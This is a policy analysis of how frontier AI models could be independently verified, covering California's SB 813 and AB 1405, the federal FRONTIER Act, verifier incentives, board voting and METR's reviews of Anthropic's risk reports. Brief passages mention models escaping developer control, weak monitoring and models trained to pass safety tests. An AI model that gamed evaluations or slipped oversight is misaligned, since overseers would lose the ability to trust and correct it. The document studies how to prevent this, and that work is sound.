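Cato would therefore split the work between several private bodies, each answering to an agency that knows its subject. One for hacking might answer to the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set the minimum tests. Either only federal agencies could impose sanctions or block a release, or they would have to promptly review any such decision by a private body before it took effect.

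This would help more with the biological test than SEC supervision would, because the health department already employs people who understand dangerous pathogens. It would work less well for a general-purpose model, whose developer might have to satisfy several bodies before each release. No existing agency is obviously suited to overseeing the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Cato itself warns that companies might look for the most lenient body.

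It seems right for government to keep the power to block models, whether there is one private body or five. Thomas's July design comes close to this, because it leaves suspensions and large fines mainly to the supervisor.

### What is lost without a supervisor?

The most obvious loss for the Standards Authority is compulsory membership. In September, Amodei argued that regulation was the best way to slow AI development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. The same reasoning applies to the body Anthropic is now helping to plan. If xAI stayed out, a member that delayed a release for the biological test would be back in the race Thomas described in April. A member could also resign when it expected a bad result, and if six companies shared the costs equally, its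 resignation would cut the budget by a sixth.

Nobody outside the Standards Authority could order it to improve a weak test. When NERC's board overrode the industry's vote on cold-weather rules, it had a deadline from FERC to meet. The Standards Authority's leaders would have no such deadline to cite when the companies paying them objected.

The authority could punish a company only in ways its members had agreed to in advance. It could expel the company, publish its failure or perhaps collect a penalty under a contract, but it couldn't take a model off the market. No agency would hear appeals or inspect the authority. If it failed a small rival's model unfairly, or treated a founding member's model leniently, the people harmed would have to rely on the press or an expensive lawsuit. Agreements between competitors about when to release their products also raise antitrust problems, which government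 supervision could help with.

INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, is the best evidence that a private body can be useful without a formal supervisor. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants, and the industry's insurer reads INPO's reports. The Standards Authority would start without a government regulator inspecting the same companies or an insurer reading its reports.

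A voluntary body could still develop good tests while Congress is undecided, and Thomas suggests how it could become a supervised one. Developers would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed the approved standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could start writing and submitting guidelines voluntarily now. CAISI could read the biological test, watch some of the testing and publish any objections, but it couldn't force the companies to act on them.

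## Should governments license competing verifiers instead?

Hassabis and Thomas each propose that one private body test frontier models. Governments could instead let several private bodies compete for the same companies' business. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators, which choose their own methods for achieving it. Every company the law covers must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The government watches the results and can take away the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

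For biological risk, the government might require that no released model raise a novice's chance of completing a worrying step by more than two percentage points. One private regulator might run the test with novices, another might inspect the training data and check the model with cheaper automated questions, and a third might rely on monitoring customers. Companies would tend to hire whichever regulator was cheapest and least disruptive, which would give all three a reason to improve their methods. Hadfield and Clark argue mainly that governments lack the technical expertise to write such methods themselves, and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves.

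California and two members of Congress have borrowed from this idea, and they call the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's law, SB 813, has kept much less of the original idea than the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

### How SB 813 changed

Senator Jerry McNerney's bill started out fairly close to a regulatory market. The March 2025 version would have had California's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Each applicant would submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with dangers such as biological weapons. The attorney general could accept or reject a plan but not change it.

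Certification was voluntary, but the reward was large, because if a certified model injured someone, nobody would be liable unless their misconduct was intentional. In an example from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the software's developer.

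Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. This was a reason to look closely at the rules on who could enter the market, though it doesn't make the proposal bad.

McNerney soon weakened the protection from lawsuits. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025), by May 2025 certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and an injured person could rebut it with evidence. By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption.

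The January version, which the Senate passed 31 to 7, would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission to designate the IVOs. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* describes the IVOs as expert panels "that act as standards bodies". They would write standards for particular industries, such as health care or energy, and certify developers that volunteered. The commission would compare the IVOs' standards, identify gaps and advise state agencies.

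Fathom compared this arrangement to FASB, which writes US accounting standards, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The comparison isn't very good, because FASB has no competitors. A US public company can't switch to a rival standards body whose rules would make its profits look higher.

By July the commission had taken over writing the standards. It would publish a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would specialize in checking systems against the advanced standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) calls them "super-auditors".

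The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which includes public notice and a right to challenge regulations in court. Committee staff suggested that working groups could draft standards for the commission, or that the commission could become more fully part of an existing agency.

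| Version | Who approves the verifiers? | Who writes the standards? | What does a developer gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | The verifiers | Protection from most injury lawsuits |
| January 2026 | A new commission | The verifiers | A certificate |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | The commission | An assessment against the state's standards |
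| Signed law, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | Nobody on the state's behalf; verifiers propose their own methods | An assessment that a court may consider |

### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, rather than to a commission. Summaries that mention a commission are describing an earlier version. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set out how to apply to be an IVO, what criteria an IVO must meet and when it can lose its status.

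The agency therefore writes rules for verifiers rather than tests for models. It must "identify and consider" standards that other organisations have published. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An applicant could include the biological test, and the agency would judge whether the applicant was competent to run it, but California would have no official version of the test.

Working groups advise the agency on which standards to recognise and on its criteria for IVOs. Their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency has to report the groups' findings to the Legislature. So the companies will have some influence over who is allowed to check them. Unlike ANSI's traditional criteria for safety standards, the law doesn't limit the companies' share of the seats.

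Almost everything in the law is voluntary for developers, and failing to follow a standard set under it can't by itself make them liable. If a model harms someone, an audit that followed one of these standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The agency must publish a notice that the state isn't endorsing any AI system.

The signed law no longer creates much of a regulatory market, because the state sets no outcome and companies don't have to buy verification. TechNet, a technology trade group, had already complained that the January version lacked "clear incentives". The law is closer to a system for accrediting auditors, which could still help a hospital or an insurer that wants an independent opinion on a model and doesn't know whom to trust. But IVOs may have few customers unless buyers, insurers or later laws start to require their assessments.

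### The auditor registry

The companion law, AB 1405, sets up the compulsory register of auditors, which the Government Operations Agency will also run. It applies to anyone who offers or conducts a "covered AI audit", which the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

A registered auditor has to name the standards it uses, such as those from ISO or NIST, and explain any claims it makes about its own accuracy. Its report must list the problems it found and anything it couldn't examine. The report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require the auditor to publish it or send it to the state.

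Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can meet most of the reporting and independence requirements by following their profession's own rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about these accountants.

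An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hoped to join an AI company could write it a favorable report and apply as soon as the audit ended.

In July 2026, the Assembly committee found that California had not enacted any law requiring independent AI audits, although lawmakers had tried several times. Business groups argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. California has now begun to set up the profession before creating much demand for it. This order makes sense, since a requirement to hire an auditor is hard to defend until it is clear who qualifies as one.

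### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after publishing their draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, and it had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

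The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes the licensing of verifiers away from CAISI and gives it to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post it would create. It divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of any lower tier.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
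| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessments |

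The annual auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the audit easily and still get a bad report from its IVO.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations after public comment. The first would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The second would govern the licensing and supervision of IVOs, including minimum requirements for their assessments. The third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger further duties.

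To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan that sets out:

- the benchmarks and methods it will use to assess developers;
- how it will recommend fixes and check that developers make them;
- how it will keep its methods up to date;
- its staff's qualifications, and any subcontractors it plans to use.

The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Because the plan would include a procedure for updating the tests, an IVO could presumably change its biological test every quarter without waiting for a new regulation. That is an advantage over the slower methods the nuclear and electricity regulators use.

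The bill lists several reasons for taking away an IVO's licence:

- Its plan was misleading.
- It failed to follow the plan in a way that seriously damaged its work.
- It lost its independence from the industry.
- Its methods became obsolete.
- It broke its duties under the Act.
- Models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

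Expert panels on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, would advise on granting and revoking licences. The Under Secretary would make the decision.

### What counts as safe enough?

In a regulatory market, the government is supposed to define the outcome. The FRONTIER Act does so in very general terms. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

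Verifiers could disagree widely about whether a particular model should pass. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, an expected loss of 100 lives. A verifier who expects the model's medical research to save 500 lives could pass it, while one who expects the research to save only 50 could fail it. Both would be following the bill's definition, even if they had run the same biological test and got the same result.

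NTIA wanted the law to set the acceptable level of risk, but under the FRONTIER Act private companies would make much of that decision, one client at a time. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by defining in the regulations how verifiers should estimate benefits, or by setting a firm limit for particular tests.

### One company under the Act

A company that had trained a model above the computing threshold, and had earned $8 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over the past three years, would be in the top tier. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the three sets of regulations would be due by 30 June. The company would have to publish its safety framework and hire an annual auditor by 1 January 2028.

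The deadline for hiring an IVO falls a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that has room for a client. If that happened on 1 October 2027, the company would have until 1 October 2028. The IVO would then have access to the company's staff, records and systems, and would report at least every six months. It would assess models that the company used only internally as well as those it released.

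Suppose the IVO reports on 1 March 2029 that the model raises novices' success on the biological test from 5% to 15%, and recommends stronger safeguards. It must send the report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has until 15 March to describe what it will do. If it takes the full two weeks, the IVO has until 22 March to judge whether the planned steps are enough. By 31 March the company must send the Under Secretary its response, along with the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

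The company could still do very little. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or submit the required documents, but no clause directly requires the company to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary would have to specify in regulations when corrective action was mandatory.

A more urgent problem would follow a different route. Say that on 10 May the IVO finds that people can easily get around the safeguards and decides that this poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, the Under Secretary's boss. The Secretary could immediately suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days. A longer suspension would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

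"Imminent" may cover many risks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a dangerous model already on the market arguably poses a present risk. A cautious IVO might refer almost every serious failure to the Secretary, while another might wait for signs that someone was planning an attack.

The bill would also make these orders the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, Commerce might have had to explain the basis for its action against Fable 5 and give Anthropic a hearing, instead of using export controls.

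The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill is meant to override state laws on frontier AI safety in California, New York and Illinois. Its examples don't include California's SB 813 or AB 1405. The bill might not override those two, because it blocks new state obligations on developers, and they mostly put obligations on verifiers and auditors.

### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

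A verifier that fails a model may lose the client. The California Senate's judiciary staff warned in 2025 that certifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards, leading to a "race to the bottom".

Leniency could be hard to spot. A verifier could run the biological test with 20 novices in each group. If the model raised their success rate from 5% to 15%, one novice would succeed without it and three with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The verifier could truthfully report no significant effect. With 400 novices in each group, the same rates would mean 20 successes against 60, and the effect would be clear. The smaller test would also be much cheaper, so a company could choose it without admitting that it wanted an easy pass.

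The FRONTIER Act has some good protections against this. The Under Secretary could require a minimum number of novices and refuse a licence to anyone who planned to use fewer. Sending reports to the government and the company at the same time makes it harder for the company to negotiate over the findings. If a report looked suspicious, the Under Secretary could order another assessment.

The threat of losing a licence is less reliable, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careful verifier's client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's client 2%. After ten years, the careful verifier would have about a 90% chance of a clean record and the lenient one about 82%, so the Under Secretary couldn't learn much from their records. The bill does allow the government to revoke a licence before anyone is hurt, but officials would first have to discover that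 a verified model wasn't safe enough.

The bill forbids companies from linking an annual auditor's pay to the audit's result but has no such ban for IVOs, which is odd because an IVO has to make the more difficult judgement. California's SB 813 does include the ban for IVOs, and the Under Secretary could add one to the federal rules on conflicts of interest. The bill also does not stop a company from replacing its IVO after a critical report, and it does not limit how long the two can work together.

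If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue the IVO only for deaths or serious injuries, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, by "clear and convincing evidence". The bill's drafters may have worried that no insurer would cover a small firm against a disaster costing billions. But this protection from lawsuits removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to refuse a client's request for a cheaper test.

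A verifier can also depend on a developer for more than its fee. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. For the investigation, METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the incident. An investigator with less money than METR would find it even harder to work without the company's help, though this arrangement doesn't show that METR was lenient.

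Competition may be limited anyway. Few developers are likely to reach the top tier, and if Fathom was right in 2025, few organisations can verify their work. An IVO with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. But a company with only three IVOs to choose from couldn't easily keep replacing them until it found a lenient one. The scarcity would also make revoking a licence awkward for the government, because it might leave several companies without a verifier. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

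The bill's protections could probably prevent the worst kinds of leniency, but only if the Under Secretary had people who could repeat a biological test and recognise a bad one. A government that licenses verifiers doesn't have to write every test, but it still has to understand them. Unlike the sponsors' June draft, the bill includes no money for this, and its fees cover only the registration of developers.

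### Who would set standards for the verifiers?

If every IVO chooses its own methods, their results will be hard to compare. Two models might each pass a biological test, one in a trial with 20 novices and its safeguards on, the other in a trial with 400 novices and its safeguards off. A hospital choosing between the models might reasonably but wrongly assume that the two results meant the same thing. Two research papers propose institutions that could set common standards for auditors.

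David Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that simply writing more audit standards could do harm, because the standards would be inconsistent and soon outdated. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board to keep revising audit methods as the technology changes. They also want auditors to examine a system's whole development process, not only the finished product.

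*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, favours an institution like the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A hospital could at least tell from the level how thorough the audit was.

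The main difference between the two institutions is that an AI version of the PCAOB could check whether auditors followed its standards, while a standards board would have to rely on somebody else to check. For example, if a standard specified how many novices to recruit, the AI version of the PCAOB could inspect an IVO's files to see whether it had recruited that many.

Given the evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits, inspection seems worth the extra cost. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a second assessment but doesn't provide for routine inspections of IVOs. The bill also leaves the minimum requirements for assessments to the Under Secretary, and a standards board could write those instead.

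Common standards would reduce the variety that makes a regulatory market attractive. If a board prescribed every detail of the biological test, IVOs would compete mainly on price. It would be better to standardise what they report, such as the number of novices, the state of the safeguards and any limits on access, and set only a minimum for the test itself. An IVO could then still use a better method, and the Under Secretary could see when a cheaper method was weaker.

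## Who should pay for the body, sit on its board and see the models?

If a law created an AI standards body, someone would still have to write its charter, which would settle who funds it, who votes, and whether testers can examine a model that its developer would rather keep private. These choices can matter as much as which agency supervises the body, and they are hard to reverse once the people who benefit from them sit on the board.

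Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy offered a fairly complete set of answers in the design they published with the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026. Nguyen used to be the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They think a FINRA-style body that reports to the SEC could work, if its founders get six things right:

- Separate organisations, with separate money, should write the safety specifications, maintain the testing equipment and evaluate the models. Only neutral money should pay for the specifications. AI companies would pay for the shared equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, with RAND, say, handling classified research and the Center for Democracy and Technology handling civil rights.
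- Each company should commit its money for several years and open its models, including unreleased ones, in the same agreement, so that it can't quietly withdraw either.
- A small group with security clearances should pass on what the intelligence agencies know about threats, without writing the tests. The body should decide from the first day which findings are public, which go only to the company and which are classified.
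- Evaluators need stable careers, scholarships in return for service, and conflict-of-interest rules, so that the job isn't just a step towards working for an AI company.
- The body should certify companies' procedures and continuous monitoring rather than one model's score on one day, and admit that its early results are provisional.
- Allied governments and public-interest groups should have reserved seats, with protected funding for studying effects on privacy and other rights.

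The first of these differs most from Hassabis's plan, in which one body would write the tests and help run them on its funders' models.

### What happened when bond issuers paid for ratings

A Council on Foreign Relations piece compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to companies that pay for their own credit ratings. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until about 1970, investors bought the ratings. The agencies then started charging the companies and banks that issued the bonds, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share a rating that only one of them had paid for.

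Before 2008, a bank that had bundled mortgages into securities could ask several agencies what rating they expected to give and hire the most generous. It needed the top rating, triple-A, because many funds could buy little else. The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

That figure alone doesn't prove that the fees were to blame, since almost everyone had been too optimistic about house prices. Better evidence comes from the 1970s, when Moody's began charging issuers about four years before Standard & Poor's did. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too.

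John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from other debts. They found that a leading rating agency had often allowed a larger triple-A portion than its own main model supported, and that the deals with the biggest adjustments suffered the worst downgrades. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that competition didn't improve ratings. As a third agency, Fitch, won more business, the other two gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. This is a reason to worry about having AI verifiers compete for clients.

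The rating agencies did better with ordinary corporate bonds than with mortgage securities, under the same fee system. They had long records of corporate defaults to learn from, and no single one of the thousands of issuers mattered much to their income. Mortgage securities were newer, and a few banks brought in much of the business. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage market in both respects.

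An industry-funded AI body could still avoid the worst of this. An issuer could choose its rater, and could drop it and withhold the fee if it didn't like the rating. A compulsory levy paid to a single body removes all three options. Such levies have funded FASB and the PCAOB since 2002. Companies might still lobby for a smaller budget, but none could withhold its payment because it had failed a test.

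### Is there enough neutral money?

The Council on Foreign Relations' rule for the specifications excludes all money that AI companies generate. This would rule out a levy on them, leaving governments and donors to pay.

Fortune (2026) reported that Congress approved $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement in January 2026, in addition to CAISI's budget of up to $10 million. Twenty good engineers could probably write and maintain a decent set of specifications. They would cost $20 million a year at Thomas's estimate of their pay, which is twice CAISI's budget, but Congress or a large foundation could afford it.

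Evaluation, by contrast, would require computing power, laboratories and hundreds of novices for each biological test. A body with a dozen members wouldn't need to spend as much as FINRA, which spends about 20 times those two federal sums combined. The Council on Foreign Relations' design appears to allow company money for evaluation, since it ties that money to access.

Neutral money also comes with conditions. A government grant may favour neither Google nor OpenAI but still favour the White House over its critics. METR, a non-profit evaluator, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it model access and tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company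 could hurt METR quite badly by withdrawing them.

So the rule seems affordable only for specifications. A compulsory levy, set by law for several years at a time, is probably the best available way to pay for testing.

### Board seats and votes

FINRA's public board members have only a narrow majority. On the *Lawfare Daily* podcast (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Duffy recalled the split as about 11 to 10 and argued that such a majority guarantees little, because public members may have the same incentives as the industry. A professor whose laboratory runs on free computing from an AI company would count as a public member under many definitions. Members can also acquire these incentives gradually after their appointment, as they take on new jobs and investments.

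The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. Suppose six of a board's 13 members come from AI companies. If the board decides by simple majority, which is seven votes, the companies need only one other member's support to pass a weak standard. A two-thirds majority is nine votes, so they would need three allies.

But the two-thirds rule also makes it harder to pass a strong standard. The seven outside members could pass one alone by simple majority, but they need two votes from the companies to reach two-thirds, so the industry has a veto.

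| Board of 13 | Votes needed | Outside votes the companies need | Company votes the outsiders need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 company seats, simple majority | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 company seats, two-thirds | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 company seats, two-thirds | 9 | 5 | 0 |

ANSI's traditional one-third limit for groups that write safety standards would allow the companies at most four seats. The nine outsiders could then pass a standard without the companies' votes, but only if all nine agreed.

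Absences can change any of these calculations. If the board counts only the members present and two outsiders miss a meeting, the six company members are a majority of the 11 who attend. The charter should therefore require a majority of all seats.

The body could also require a two-thirds vote to weaken a test but only a simple majority to strengthen it. This is attractive when tests change every quarter, because a veto would otherwise keep outdated tests in place. But somebody would have to decide which changes count as weakening, and that wouldn't always be obvious. For example, replacing 400 novices with a cheaper automated test might make the test weaker or stronger.

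Nguyen said on the podcast that the board's membership could wait until funding, talent and access were settled. Tabassi wouldn't give the board the power to write rules, approve them or settle disputes. Even a board without those powers would normally choose the chief executive and approve the budget, so leaving its membership until last seems risky.

### Who would do the work?

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Nguyen complained that AI companies hire the competent auditors and then ask why there aren't any.

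A standards body could recruit from AI companies, borrow their engineers, as INPO does from nuclear utilities, or train new graduates. Recruits from industry know where to look for problems, but they may own shares in the company they examine. Borrowed engineers return to their employer, which may hold an unfavourable report against them. New graduates have neither conflict of interest, but they would take years to become useful.

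Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a critical newsletter, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it followed accountants' independence rules. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

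Gyges is right about the standard, but banning everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave nobody qualified. A more workable rule would ban shares outright, make staff disclose close relationships, and keep them off cases that involve those people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The charter should also require departing evaluators to wait some months, with pay, before they join a company they have tested. California's auditor law no longer requires a waiting period.

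### What METR could see at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models, with some material removed. The company concluded that misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR read the internal version and published its assessment on 20 October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would therefore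 have got too favourable an impression.

The review had serious limits. METR based it solely on the internal report, so the reviewers relied on Anthropic's selection of the evidence. Anthropic could also have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. To its credit, it did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. But readers cannot know how often evaluators soften a draft because a company can veto it.

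By then Anthropic had announced better terms. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. The company is developing three levels of access:

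| Level | What evaluators see | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Yes, though Anthropic can redact and evaluators can publicly object |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | On similar terms to the second level |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It is at the first level, so the evaluators closest to the biological test have the weakest right to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review.

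Anthropic still chooses whether to do any of this. It picks its evaluators and, as Gyges points out, can revoke their authority. A contract like the one the Council on Foreign Relations proposes would bind the company more firmly, and a law with fines for refusing access would bind it more firmly still. Either should cover raw evidence, such as test logs and private interviews with staff, because an evaluator who reads only the company's report can't find what the company left out.

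### Keeping secrets

A body with access to every frontier model before release would be, in the Council on Foreign Relations' words, one of the world's "highest-value espionage targets". METR (2026) reports two milder incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to some publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

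One option is to keep the evidence at the companies and send evaluators there, as METR now does at Anthropic. A single break-in then can't expose every developer, but the evaluators work on equipment that the company controls. A central laboratory would give them more independence and make results easier to compare, but it would also be a much more attractive target for attackers.

The Council on Foreign Relations' three levels of disclosure would limit the damage from a leak. For the biological test, the public might learn that a model with its safeguards on had exceeded the limit in a trial with 400 novices per group. The company would also learn how the novices got round the safeguards. Only people with clearances would see which steps towards a weapon the model had made easier.

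Officials might classify the first kind of finding along with the third, especially if it was embarrassing. The charter could guard against that by listing what the body must always publish, including whether the model passed.

### What the public gets to read

METR published its second review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. The review drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

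In a related report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the danger.

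That is a reasonable argument, and also a convenient one. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. In an earlier review, of a report on the Claude Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) used four criteria that a standards body could adopt:

- how much the company removed, and of what kind;
- whether its stated reasons are convincing;
- whether it struck a fair balance with the public's interest in knowing;
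- whether the missing material affects any disagreement between company and reviewer.

Redactions don't always remove important information. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

But even an honest summary may not be enough to develop standards. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders can't examine. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a company's training may simply have taught its model to do well on the tests. If only METR sees the evidence, other scientists can't work out why METR reached its conclusion or design a better test.

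A published pass can mislead people too. While at NIST, Tabassi worried that the public would take "passed" to mean "safe". Tests tend to become training targets once companies have to pass them. Companies can also run a test privately and submit a model only when they know the result. The body should at least publish what each test covered, how uncertain the result was and how many attempts the company reported.

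### Who hears appeals?

A company that fails the biological test will want to appeal. The board could hear the appeal, but its company members would then be judging a competitor, and they would make money if it were delayed by a month. A separate panel with no current industry employees would be fairer. Letting the company appeal further to the supervising agency and the courts, as FINRA's members can, would take longer but would protect a small developer from a body that its rivals pay for.

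The panel would need authority to examine the science. An appeal limited to procedure, like most of ANSI's, wouldn't help a company complaining that the novices in the two groups had different training.

A strict rule should require the panel to combine the results of any retests, or to order one larger trial instead, so that a company can't keep only its best result. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing by luck, letting the company demand two retests and keep the best of the three results raises that chance to about 49%.

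Outsiders should also be able to appeal when a model passes, because the company has no reason to challenge a lenient result and the people it might harm usually have no standing to do so. A charter could let the supervising agency or a set number of qualified scientists demand a review.

### An independent board or an agency under the White House?

None of these rules can remove the danger of political pressure. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will (Mukunda, 2026, *AI has no future without credible regulation*). Lawfare concluded that the decision takes away a popular option for AI, a commission whose members the president can't remove.

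In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, so any AI regulator would too. The leading companies already publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some of their models. Gadinis thinks they lack a written standard they must meet and auditors to check that they meet it. An independent private board could write the standard.

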